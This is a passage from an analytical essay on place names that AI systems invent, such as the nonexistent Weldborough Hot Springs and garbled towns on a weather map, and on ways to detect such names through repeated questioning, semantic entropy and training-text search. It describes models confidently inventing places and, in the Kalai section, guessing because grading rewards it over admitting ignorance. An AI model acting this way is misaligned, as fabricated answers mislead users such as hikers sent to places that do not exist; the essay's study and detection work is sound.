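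It is less clear how much of the invention of place names this argument explains. By Kalai and Vempala's reasoning, there is no statistical need for a model to invent things of a kind that its training text usually mentions more than once. They give published articles as an example, since even an article that nobody cites appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. Towns are similar, because they appear in censuses, in timetables and on road signs. A small spring on a farm is more likely to be mentioned only once. Yet models have been notorious for making up articles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store all the titles. The same could be true of town names.

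Place names are also less arbitrary than the theory assumes. If there is a town called Weldborough, there is very probably a Weldborough Road, whether or not any document mentions it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) adapt the theory to such cases in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They divide unseen statements into a small "frontier" of plausible candidates and a large remainder that is almost all false. If every candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of true to false output there lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). A model therefore makes, on average, one correct guess for each wrong one when α and β are both 0.5, and nine when both are 0.9.

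Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their version on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, and found that models trained on more facts that appeared only once also made more new guesses that were correct. The exact ratios may not hold for names of roads and villages, but there too a model can output a name that was missing from its training text and happens to belong to a real place.

### Why a model does not say that it doesn't know

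Kalai and Vempala did not account for a model that can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues added prompts and the answer "I don't know" to the theory. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This guarantee requires a great deal of text, because several amounts must be subtracted from the 20%, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples this amount is about 90 percentage points, so there is no guarantee, but with a hundred million it is about 1.5.

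Kalai and colleagues relate producing answers to judging them. A model that lists only real springs has, in effect, separated real spring names from false ones. They therefore use the model as a classifier, which labels an answer valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and apply it to a mixture of half valid answers and half errors. Apart from small corrections, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least about twice the share of answers that the classifier mislabels. If it mislabels 10% of names, at least about 20% of the names that the model outputs will be false.

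This applies to the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that invented answers survive this training because of how the field grades its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

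"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and subtracting points for mistakes. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.9.

Invention is not inevitable, although the title of the 2024 paper seems to imply otherwise. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that wouldn't matter to somebody planning a hike.

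### Two places put together from real names

In July 2025, the travel company Tasmania Tours published an article on its website about the seven best hot-spring experiences in Tasmania, including Weldborough Hot Springs. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reports that the article called the springs a "tranquil haven" in the forests of the north-east and a favourite among hikers. Weldborough is a real town about 110 kilometres from Launceston, but it has no hot springs. The owner said that an outside firm had used AI to produce the company's marketing, and that the article went online without his usual check while he was abroad.

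Visitors began asking for the springs in September. Kristy Probert, who runs the hotel in Weldborough, told Ralphs that she was soon getting about five calls and two or three arrivals a day, and that she promised free beer to anyone who found the springs. The local river is so cold that people who search it for sapphires and tin wear wetsuits.

The article mixed the false entry with real places. According to *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026), it also listed the Hastings thermal springs and Liawenee, which it described as the coldest place in Australia. That description doesn't fit a list of hot springs. If the prompt asked for seven hot springs, the model may have run out of real ones, and an answer with only three would have looked like a failure to do the task.

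No spring fits the article's description of Weldborough Hot Springs. The Weld River might fit parts of it, being near the town and peaceful, but being hot surely counts for more than being peaceful. By the descriptivist rule, then, nothing fits the description well enough to be what the name refers to, and the name is empty.

The causal-historical theory gives the same result for a different reason. "Weldborough" presumably still refers to the town, but the longer name originated in the blog post. The visitors picked it up as Kripke describes, and their chain of use is unbroken, but it leads back to the blog post rather than to a spring.

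The Peruvian case is similar but less well documented. QOSHE's *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* (2025) reprints a BBC report in which a guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, recalls overhearing two tourists who planned to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed him a screenshot that was "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives". There is no such canyon. The tourists had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road near Mollepata, where a wrong turn can leave hikers at 4,000 metres without a phone signal.

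Gongora Meza said that the name combined two places unrelated to the description. The report does not include their names. The obvious candidates are Humantay, a mountain in that part of the Andes with a well-known lake below it, and the Sacred Valley, which is also near Cusco.

A descriptivist could conclude that the name is empty for either of two reasons. The text may have described features that no canyon has, or it may have consisted of adjectives like "majestic", which fit many Peruvian canyons equally well. On the causal-historical theory, the vagueness makes no difference, because nobody had passed the whole name on.

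Corry (2026), in *What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions*, reported in September 2026 that such destinations were still becoming more common.

### A map of Idaho

On 3 January 2026, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie in Idaho. The map, described in Mellen's Washington Post article *'Whata Bod'*, gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed lighter gusts for "Whata Bod", just to the south. Neither town exists. The agency confirmed that the office had made the base map with generative AI, and it deleted the post. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* adds that a replacement map, apparently also AI-generated, contained fewer errors.

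These names may be garbled versions of real ones, though most of the coverage treated them as invented, like the springs at Weldborough. The agency's spokeswoman spoke of "illegible city names", which suggests that the originals were legible, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* records both fabricated and misspelled names on the map. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Invented Fake Towns In Idaho* proposes that "Orangeotild" is Grangeville. Another replies that this makes no sense, because Grangeville is hundreds of miles from Camas Prairie.

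The objection seems to rest on a confusion, since Idaho has more than one Camas Prairie. A snow advisory from the same Missoula office, carried by the forecast site Foreca, lists "Camas Prairie, Grangeville and vicinity, White Bird Grade" together. The small town of White Bird would make a good original for "Whata Bod". Both names have two words, the first starting with "Wh" and with "t" as its fourth letter, the second starting with "B" and ending in "d". "Orangeotild" and "Grangeville" each have eleven letters, with the same letter in six positions, and it is easy to misdraw a G as an O.

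The geography also fits. Weather Underground's *Grangeville, ID Severe Weather Alert* (2026) places Grangeville at 45.93° north and 116.12° west, and its *White Bird, ID Severe Weather Alert* (2026) places White Bird at 45.76° north and 116.3° west. White Bird is therefore about 19 kilometres south and 14 kilometres west of Grangeville, which agrees reasonably well with "just south". All this is still conjecture, because the weather service has not said which towns the map was meant to show.

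If the conjecture is right, "Orangeotild" is a bad copy of "Grangeville", and it is natural to say that it refers to Grangeville. A name can still refer when it is written wrongly or damaged. A clerk who writes "Jonh" in a register has recorded John, and a photocopy of a town's name with one letter smudged still refers to that town. An image generator that was producing the name "Grangeville" and drew some of its letters wrongly has done much the same thing, so "Orangeotild" refers to Grangeville if copied names refer at all.

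Both theories allow the label to refer to Grangeville, but for different reasons. The only description the map label gives is a position and a chance of wind. If "Orangeotild" is where Grangeville should be, Grangeville fits that description, and a descriptivist can say that the label refers to it even if the letters are random. On the causal-historical theory, the letters have to come from the name "Grangeville", and the position is irrelevant. The difference matters because Mellen reports that the map contained geographical errors as well as misspellings. If the label had been fifty kilometres further east, the description would fit another town or none, but a chain of copying would still lead to Grangeville.

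A warning that Orangeotild does not exist would be correct but almost useless to someone who lives in the real town. She needs to know that the 10% chance of high winds is for her town. A detector that compares names with a list of real places should therefore also look for near matches in the same area before it flags a name as invented.

### Marion Starlight

So far, no name that a model made up from scratch has turned out to refer, but Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe one that probably does. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, had a part in the Committee of Public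 Safety during the Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794.

This is recognisably Maximilien Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have come to refer to him through the training text. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and it challenges the view that models only pass on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. They also propose a harder test, in which the things named are new too: a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe the picture.

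A defender of the library view can look for a person whose intentions gave the name its referent. Lederman and Mahowald consider four kinds of people, including those who rate a model's answers during training, but they expect a model without such training to manage the task too. Another kind is the model's creators, who might have intended its words to be meaningful in general, as the maker of a thermometer intends any reading to stand for a temperature, even one nobody has ever thought of. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred in one case and not in the other.

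The third candidate is the user, who asked for a new name for a real person. They object by imagining a process that feeds random prompts to a model and happens to produce the same prompt. It seems to them that the model's answer would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. Readers are the fourth and, they think, the most promising candidate, but a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand means nothing, even though a reader can understand it just as well as one that somebody wrote.

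They suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. A desire for coffee explains why a woman walks into a café better than an account of her cells does, but supposing that an apple desires to fall explains nothing that gravity doesn't. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count the Starlight case as some evidence that models have intentions. They also mention that one could deny that the new name refers.

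The user seems a better candidate for fixing the name's reference than they allow. In the real case, somebody did type the request, and that request works as a rule for what the returned name refers to. The random prompt example will convince only readers who already feel that its output refers. A sceptic could reply that the output refers no more than the sentence about Peano that the ants traced.

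Whichever explanation is right, "Marion Starlight" resembles "Jack the Ripper" in that somebody, or something, introduced the name for whoever fits a description, and someone does fit it. Koch set this possibility aside. But even if a model intended "Weldborough Hot Springs" to name a spring, the name does not refer, because there is no such spring. Le Verrier's "Vulcan" likewise does not refer, because the planet he meant to name does not exist.

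The descriptions don't fit Robespierre perfectly. The pamphlet also argued for the rights of the third estate, which sounds more like Emmanuel Sieyès, who wrote *What Is the Third Estate?* but lived until 1836. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just served on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. On Kripke's version of the descriptivist rule, the name refers to whoever fits most of the descriptions, possibly weighted by importance. That is probably still Robespierre, and the rule depends only on the text. On the causal-historical theory, the name refers to the person it was introduced for. If the model had in some sense settled on Saint-Just and then described him badly, the name refers to Saint-Just. If it had settled on nobody and merely continued a story about the French Revolution in a plausible way, it is doubtful that the name was introduced for anyone, unless the user's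 request was enough.

A model can also invent a new name for a real place. If asked to pick a real city and describe it under a made-up name, it might write about "Brindlemere", which has a tall iron tower, a river called the Seine and a museum with the *Mona Lisa*. "Brindlemere" refers to Paris, even though no gazetteer contains the name.

| Name | Descriptivist verdict | Causal-historical verdict | What a user needs to know |
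|---|---|---|---|
| Weldborough Hot Springs | Refers to nothing, because no spring near the town fits | Refers to nothing, because the name starts with the article | The town is real and the springs are not |
| Sacred Canyon of Humantay | Refers to nothing, because no canyon fits or too many do | Refers to nothing, though "Humantay" has a history of its own | There is no canyon to hike to |
| Orangeotild, Whata Bod | Grangeville and White Bird, if the labels stand in the right places | Grangeville and White Bird, if the letters are garbled copies of those names | Which real towns the forecast is for |
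| Marion Starlight | Robespierre, who fits most of the account | Robespierre, if the model or the user's request tied the name to him | The name is made up and the man is real |

Only the first two names are invented in the sense that worries travellers. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar name would also flag the others, misleading people about whether those names refer to anything real.

### What to expect of an invented name

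Each theory can yield a testable prediction. If descriptivism is right and a model has named a place that doesn't exist, no single place should satisfy most of what the model outputs about it. A search finds no candidate for Weldborough Hot Springs. If the model describes a canyon only with adjectives, a search may find dozens of candidates, and the name also fails to refer because the description doesn't single one out.

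If asked ten times for the elevation of an invented spring, a model may well output several different elevations, although it could also settle on one and repeat it. This further prediction depends on how models work as well as on descriptivism. Texts about a real spring tend to give the same elevation because they trace back to the same spring. For an invented spring, the model has only the general pattern of springs to go on.

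The causal-historical theory predicts that nobody used an invented name for the supposed place before the model output it, and that all later uses lead back to that output. The Weldborough hot springs fit this prediction well. The article appeared in July 2025, and the hotel's owner was puzzled when people first asked her about hot springs that September. If the springs were real, someone would presumably have asked earlier. However, the prediction applies to names, not exact spellings. "Orangeotild" probably doesn't appear in any text from before January 2026, but it is a garbling of "Grangeville", which is common on older maps of Idaho.

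The two predictions would differ if a model guessed correctly. Suppose a model outputs "Weldborough Road" without any earlier exposure to the name, and describes it as a road at Weldborough. A real road may well fit that description, even though no earlier use in the training text led to the name. The opposite happens when a model outputs the name of a real hamlet but describes it entirely falsely, as with Jonah.

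## Testing a name by the descriptions the model gives

Strawson's procedure pools what a name's users believe about its bearer. A tester can adapt it by replacing the users with repeated sessions of a model. A program asks about the name in each session, measures how well the answers agree, and looks for a single place that fits most of them.

Only the search for a place that fits the model's descriptions follows from descriptivism. Measuring agreement among the model's answers relies on the further assumption that they vary more for an invented place than for a real one.

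### The procedure

1. Open about ten fresh sessions, with web search switched off.
2. In each one, ask what kind of place it is, which town is nearest, how high it lies and when it was founded or first recorded. Accept "I don't know" as an answer.
3. Reduce each answer to a short entry, such as "hot spring" or "1,640 m". For each question, work out the share of pairs of sessions whose entries match.
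4. Correct that share for the agreement that the name alone would produce.
5. Combine the most common entries into one description. Then search a gazetteer, a database of places with their locations and types, for places that fit most of it, whatever they are called.

The sessions should not contain the text in which the name first appeared. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared false claims that started a run with false claims that directly followed another in the same response. In four small models, a standard measure of disagreement between repeated answers was 28–34% lower for the later claims. This suggests that if a tester pastes the model's paragraph about "Tarrowby Hot Springs" into the question, the answers will agree more than they should. Web search has a similar effect, since all ten sessions may read the same false article.

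The tester also has to choose a temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable continuation. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models gave more false answers with high certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, so 1 is the safer choice. Varying the wording of the questions may help too, as in SAC³, an earlier method that *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) describes.

If the model answers "I don't know" in ten sessions, the answers match but describe nothing. A pair of answers should therefore count as a match only if both contain a description.

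### A scored example

All the answers and scores in this example are invented. The model answers the same five questions about Weldborough Hot Springs in each of five sessions, which gives ten pairs of answers to each question.

| Question | Answers | Pairs that match | Expected from the name | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of place | hot spring, five times | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Nearest town | Weldborough, five times | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
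| Water temperature, within 2 °C | 38, 40, 38, 42, 37 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Distance from town, within 1 km | 2, 6, 3, 11, 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Year of discovery, within 5 years | 1878, 1902, 1881, 1934, 1911 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

On average, 58% of pairs match, which looks like fairly good agreement. But a model can answer the first two questions from the name alone, without any information about a spring. The correction removes this cheap agreement:

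> corrected score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Statisticians use the same formula, Cohen's kappa, to correct for chance agreement when two people sort items into categories. A question with an expected agreement of 1 provides no information, so we exclude it. The average of the other three scores is 0.07.

Suppose the five sessions had instead described a real spring, with all five giving the same temperature and four agreeing on its distance from town and year of discovery. The uncorrected average would be 0.84 and the corrected one about 0.69. The correction widens the gap between the real spring and the invented one from 0.26 to 0.62.

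To estimate the expected agreement, a tester can make up names of the same form for towns that certainly have no hot springs and ask the model the same questions about these decoys. If the model tends to give 38 °C for any hot spring, it will do so for the decoys too, and agreement on 38 °C will be weak evidence.

The distance and year differ across the five sessions, so the combined description is just a hot spring near Weldborough with water at about 38 °C. The next step is to look for a place that fits it. A candidate could get four points for being in the right place, four for being the right kind of thing and two for the temperature, and need seven to count as fitting most of the description. The town of Weldborough gets four for its location. The Hastings thermal springs, at the other end of Tasmania, get four for being springs and at most two for their temperature. Nothing reaches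 seven, so the name is empty on the descriptivist rule. It would also be empty if several places had reached seven, because the description would not single one out.

The search still uses information contained in the name, although that information doesn't count as agreement. For example, a spring 200 kilometres from Weldborough is not what anyone would mean by "Weldborough Hot Springs". A model can therefore pass the search by guessing well. Its answers about "Weldborough Road" may agree only that it is a road at Weldborough, yet exactly one road may fit. A unique fit should outweigh poor agreement, because a traveller would not want a warning about that road.

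### Papers that may not exist

The closest experiment to this test used academic references. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched the web for each title in quotation marks and labelled it invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the labels for GPT-4, and each agreed with at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

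Agrawal and colleagues then asked the same model in three separate sessions who had written each work. The model also estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the average overlap was the title's score. They took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Witnesses who saw the same object will describe it alike, but people who are making it up probably will not.

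They measured success by the area under a curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing at random would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. Asking GPT-4 for a work's authors gave 0.878, and asking it ten times whether the work existed did about as well, at 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better than asking whether the work existed. Combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model, but none of the methods was much use with the smallest Llama 2 models.

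This experiment tested whether a thing exists, but did not check whether the answers were true. If the model had credited a real paper to the same wrong people three times, the paper would have scored as well as one credited to the right authors. The models also generated the titles, just as they generate the place names that worry travellers.

Agrawal and colleagues list the scores of 30 real and 30 invented titles each from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Flagging every title with a score of zero would have caught 26 of GPT-4's invented titles and wrongly flagged two real ones. For ChatGPT, it would have caught 23 invented titles and wrongly flagged eight real ones.

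The invented titles that passed the test show why it needs a correction for descriptive names. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title that began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", it named John Tukey, who wrote a classic book of that name, in two of three sessions. Agrawal and colleagues explain that in such cases the model kept producing a likely author based on the title. A model can likewise produce a likely town, river and county from the name of a spring.

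Decoys would help here only if they resembled the name closely enough. Random computer science titles would not show that the phrase "Exploratory Data Analysis" leads the model to mention Tukey. One would need other invented titles containing the same three words, just as one needs decoys such as "Weldborough Gorge" to show what the town's name contributes to "Weldborough Hot Springs".

### Answers that may be wrong

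Most work on agreement has instead used it to judge whether an answer is right. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried to detect what they call confabulations, false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. This is difficult because right answers also vary, at least in their wording. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer in different words.

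Their method samples ten answers and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If a share p of the answers falls into a group, the semantic entropy is

> −Σ p ln p,

added up over all the groups. This is the simpler of their two versions, which only needs the answers themselves. The other also uses the probabilities that the model gives to them.

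Suppose that we ask the model in ten sessions which town is nearest to Tarrowby Hot Springs. If it answers Elko every time, the semantic entropy is 0. If it answers Elko five times, Wells three times and Ely twice, the entropy is about 1.03, and if it names ten different towns, the entropy is 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its largest possible value, here 2.30, which turns 1.03 into 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

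Farquhar and colleagues tried this with six models on five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and school mathematics. The average AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer looks more certain than a wrong one, was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning and used only the probability of the exact words. They also tested 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. These experiments show that disagreement is a sign of error about real things, but they don't show how the measure would behave for a person who never existed.

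The method wrongly flagged a model's correct answer that a television service had launched on 1 October 1998. Some of the repeated answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method put them in different groups. The scored example allows a margin for numbers because this problem can affect dates and elevations.

In later tests, semantic entropy worked less well on long answers than on short ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. On short trivia answers, its AUC was 0.91 for a small Llama model and 0.81 for a large one. On long answers full of names and dates, its AUC was only about 0.72 and 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items, it caught 39% of the incorrect ones in the large model's long answers. A travel article is a long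 answer, so it is probably better to take each name out of the article and ask about it separately.

These figures count invented names together with errors about real things. Another model searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not, so an invented person and a real date attached to the wrong event both counted as errors. So did items for which the search found too little information. A real hamlet with no presence on the web would therefore have counted as a hallucination, and flagging it would have counted as a correct detection.

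### One false story every time

Measures of disagreement can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers to each question and picked out the errors that the model repeated every time. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

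The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since errors that never vary have very little entropy. Their frequency is more worrying. As models got larger, varying errors became much rarer, while repeated ones stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If this also holds for invented places, agreement will be a less useful sign in larger models, because a larger share of their remaining inventions will be consistent.

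Developers' later training also seems to make answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), all ten sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. On those questions, measures of disagreement did no better than chance. In a comparison, Qwen3-14B gave uniform answers to 1% of the questions before that training and 28.5% afterwards. A trained Mistral model gave uniform answers to only 1%, so the problem depends heavily on the model. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that several detection scores were much better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones.

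Decoys would expose a model like this. If it describes every decoy in the same way each time, the expected agreement is close to 1, and the corrected score can measure almost nothing. The tester would at least learn that agreement among that model's descriptions is not evidence. But the test would miss a false story that a model has attached to only one name, perhaps because it learned the story from an article like the one about Weldborough.

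Another option is to ask a second model. Ten sessions with one model are not ten independent checks, because even though the model doesn't remember earlier sessions, it will make the same guess again if the guess is a natural one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. That is encouraging, but these were trivia and science questions about real things, so the result may not hold for invented names.

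Some evidence about names for things that don't exist comes from software. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name, and public registries list every package, so anyone can check whether a name is real. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models and checked the package names in the answers. There were 104 invented names that all five models produced. In the earlier study that Churilov repeated, which tested 2024 models, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model.

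A second model often won't confirm an invented name, but its agreement doesn't prove that the thing exists. Churilov asked each model each question once and compared only the names, not the descriptions. But programmers tend to name packages after what they do, so five models would probably also agree about what a nonexistent package is for. They might agree just as easily that the nonexistent "Weldborough Hot Springs" is a quiet spot in the forest.

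### When the description fits the wrong place, or none

In Kripke's argument from error, people who say "Gödel" have a description that fits only Schmidt. The test can go wrong in a similar way. A model might invent a canyon's name and then describe a real canyon with a different name, much as GPT-4 gave a real book's authors for an invented book. The model's answers would agree, and exactly one place would fit them. Under the descriptivist rule, the name would refer to that canyon. A causal-historical theorist would deny this, since nobody has ever called the canyon by that name. A program would help a hiker more by giving the real canyon's name and position, with a note that the article uses a different name, than by reporting only "exists".

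The test can raise a false alarm when the model has learned errors about a real place. Suppose that the only mention of a real hamlet in a model's training text puts it on the wrong river and calls it a mining town, when it has only ever had farms. The model may repeat these errors in every session. Its descriptions then agree with each other but fit no place, as they would if the model told a consistent story about an invented hamlet. The test cannot distinguish the two cases, because it checks only whether the descriptions agree and whether any place fits them. A tester should therefore treat high agreement without a fitting place as unresolved, not as proof that the model invented the name.

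A more common problem is likely to be a real hamlet about which the model has learned almost nothing. The model then guesses, and its guesses vary as they would for an invented name. ChatGPT's eight real book titles with a score of zero are examples. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides further evidence, although it measured how often models decline to answer, not how well their answers agree. It built more than 60,000 names of nonexistent things from parts of real names, and compared a selection of them with rare and common real names. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, the rate of declining for invented names correlated at 0.777 with the rate for rare real names, but at only 0.306 with the rate for common ones.

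Jung and Gonen see this as a reason to substitute invented names for rare ones when studying models. It is a problem for detection, because obscure places are the ones whose existence a reader can't judge unaided. If the test required less agreement, it would wrongly reject fewer real hamlets but accept more invented ones.

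## Searching the training text for earlier uses of the name

On the causal-historical theory, a name can inherit a referent only from an earlier use, which will usually be in the training text. A tester who can search this text can therefore ignore the model's descriptions and look for an attestation, a recorded earlier use of the name for the supposed place. If the tester finds none, that is evidence that the model invented the name, though the strength of this evidence depends on the kind of place.

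### The procedure

1. List the name and the variants under which people might have recorded it.
2. Search an index of the training text for every variant.
3. Keep the hits that concern the supposed place.
4. Group the hits that copy one another or go back to the same source.
5. Count the groups. This is the number of independent attestations.

The first step matters because a computer treats "Mt Corvane" and "Mount Corvane" as different strings. The list should cover abbreviations, accents, hyphens, capitals, singular and plural forms, and older spellings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem with computer programs. When someone copies a program and renames its variables, each new name breaks up the matching text. A tool that looks for exact matches did well on passages of seven tokens (the fragments of text that a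 model processes), but it fell far behind another method on passages of more than 15. Place names are short, so a change is less likely, but a single changed letter prevents an exact match.

Looser matching has its own cost. A search loose enough to connect "Orangeotild" with "Grangeville" would also return a great many unrelated words.

### How to search a trillion words

Reading the whole training text for each name would take far too long, so search programs prepare an index in advance. A common kind is the suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "aabaca", whose six suffixes in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order, counting from 0: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4.

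Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other in the list. The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times in the string. To count a longer string, the program repeatedly halves the list to find the first and last suffixes that begin with that string. A list of a trillion entries needs only about 40 halvings.

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues built, does this with tokens instead of letters. Its index for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one machine. Infini-gram can count any string in less than 20 milliseconds on average and find documents that combine several terms, such as "Weldborough" with either "hot spring" or "thermal spring". *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) uses a more compact index to make 46 terabytes of Internet text searchable.

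### From hits to independent attestations

Some hits are other words that contain the name, such as "Annex" in a search for "Ann". For this reason, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025, *Critical Confabulation*) had to read samples of the surrounding text when they searched the training text of the OLMo-2 models for the names of real people.

Other hits concern a different place with the same name. A search for the imaginary fishing hamlet of "Aberdeen" would return a great many hits, none of them about the hamlet. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) describes a place-name database in which 8,745 of 51,249 names (17.1%) belong to more than one place. About 56% of the American names in the database recur within the United States, compared with 9% of the Brazilian names within Brazil.

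A tester can deal with this by keeping only hits that mention the right county or river within, say, 1,000 tokens. This will lose some genuine uses of the name, since a local newspaper may leave out a county its readers already know. If only a few hits remain, it is better to read them all.

The next step is to remove copies. Suppose a model describes "Pellam Spring" in a Nevada county, and a search returns 40 hits (the name and the numbers are invented). Twenty-five of them concern other springs, a street or a family called Pellam. Of the remaining 15, nine repeat an entry in a government list, four are travel pages with the same sentence about healing waters, one is a surveyor's report from 1911, and one is a rancher's letter to a newspaper. That makes at most four independent sources. If the list took the name from the surveyor's report and the travel pages took it from the list, only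 the report and the letter are independent. They are also the only sources that clearly come from what Evans calls producers of the name, people who had dealings with the spring itself.

A program can find passages with nearly the same wording, but it can't easily tell that differently worded pages have a common source. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) give an example in *The Ghost Couple*. When they asked one version of Claude for a pair of fictional experts, it named both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of its responses. A web search for the pair returned 515 pages, of which 460 had both names in the title or description. The two appear as volcano experts on one site and in other roles elsewhere. Real people have these names, but in the cases they document, Brzozowski and Chung found nobody with the stated name in the stated field and institution.

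The people who published these pages could all have got the names from a model without copying from each other. The pages are therefore not independent attestations, even if their wording differs. The same could happen with place names if models also tend to reuse certain names for invented villages.

Publication dates can also be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a repository for research papers, that named nonexistent journals and gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023. The registration service's timestamps showed that 99% of the records were registered in March and April 2026. A tester who wants uses of a name from before language models became common should rely on timestamps that the uploader cannot edit, or on scans of printed books.

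One genuine earlier use is enough in principle to start a chain of use, but a single hit may be a misprint or come from a novel, so a second, independent one adds considerable support. Even many independent uses wouldn't guarantee that the place exists, as "Vulcan" shows.

### Matching text and its influence on the model

OLMoTrace is a tool that connects a model's answer to its training text. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which has published everything it trained them on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

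1. It finds each stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text and is not part of a longer matching stretch.
2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest tokens. Their number is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

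This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

If the training text mentions Weldborough and hot springs but never "Weldborough Hot Springs", no matching stretch can contain the whole name, though one may end at "Weldborough" and another begin at "Hot". But a name that isn't highlighted may still appear in the training text, because the second step discards most matching stretches. In an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps only 23 stretches, and a short name made of common words may not be among them. Counting how often the name occurs in the training text is a better test.

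Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat documents with highlighted matches as causes of the model's output, or as evidence that the output is true.

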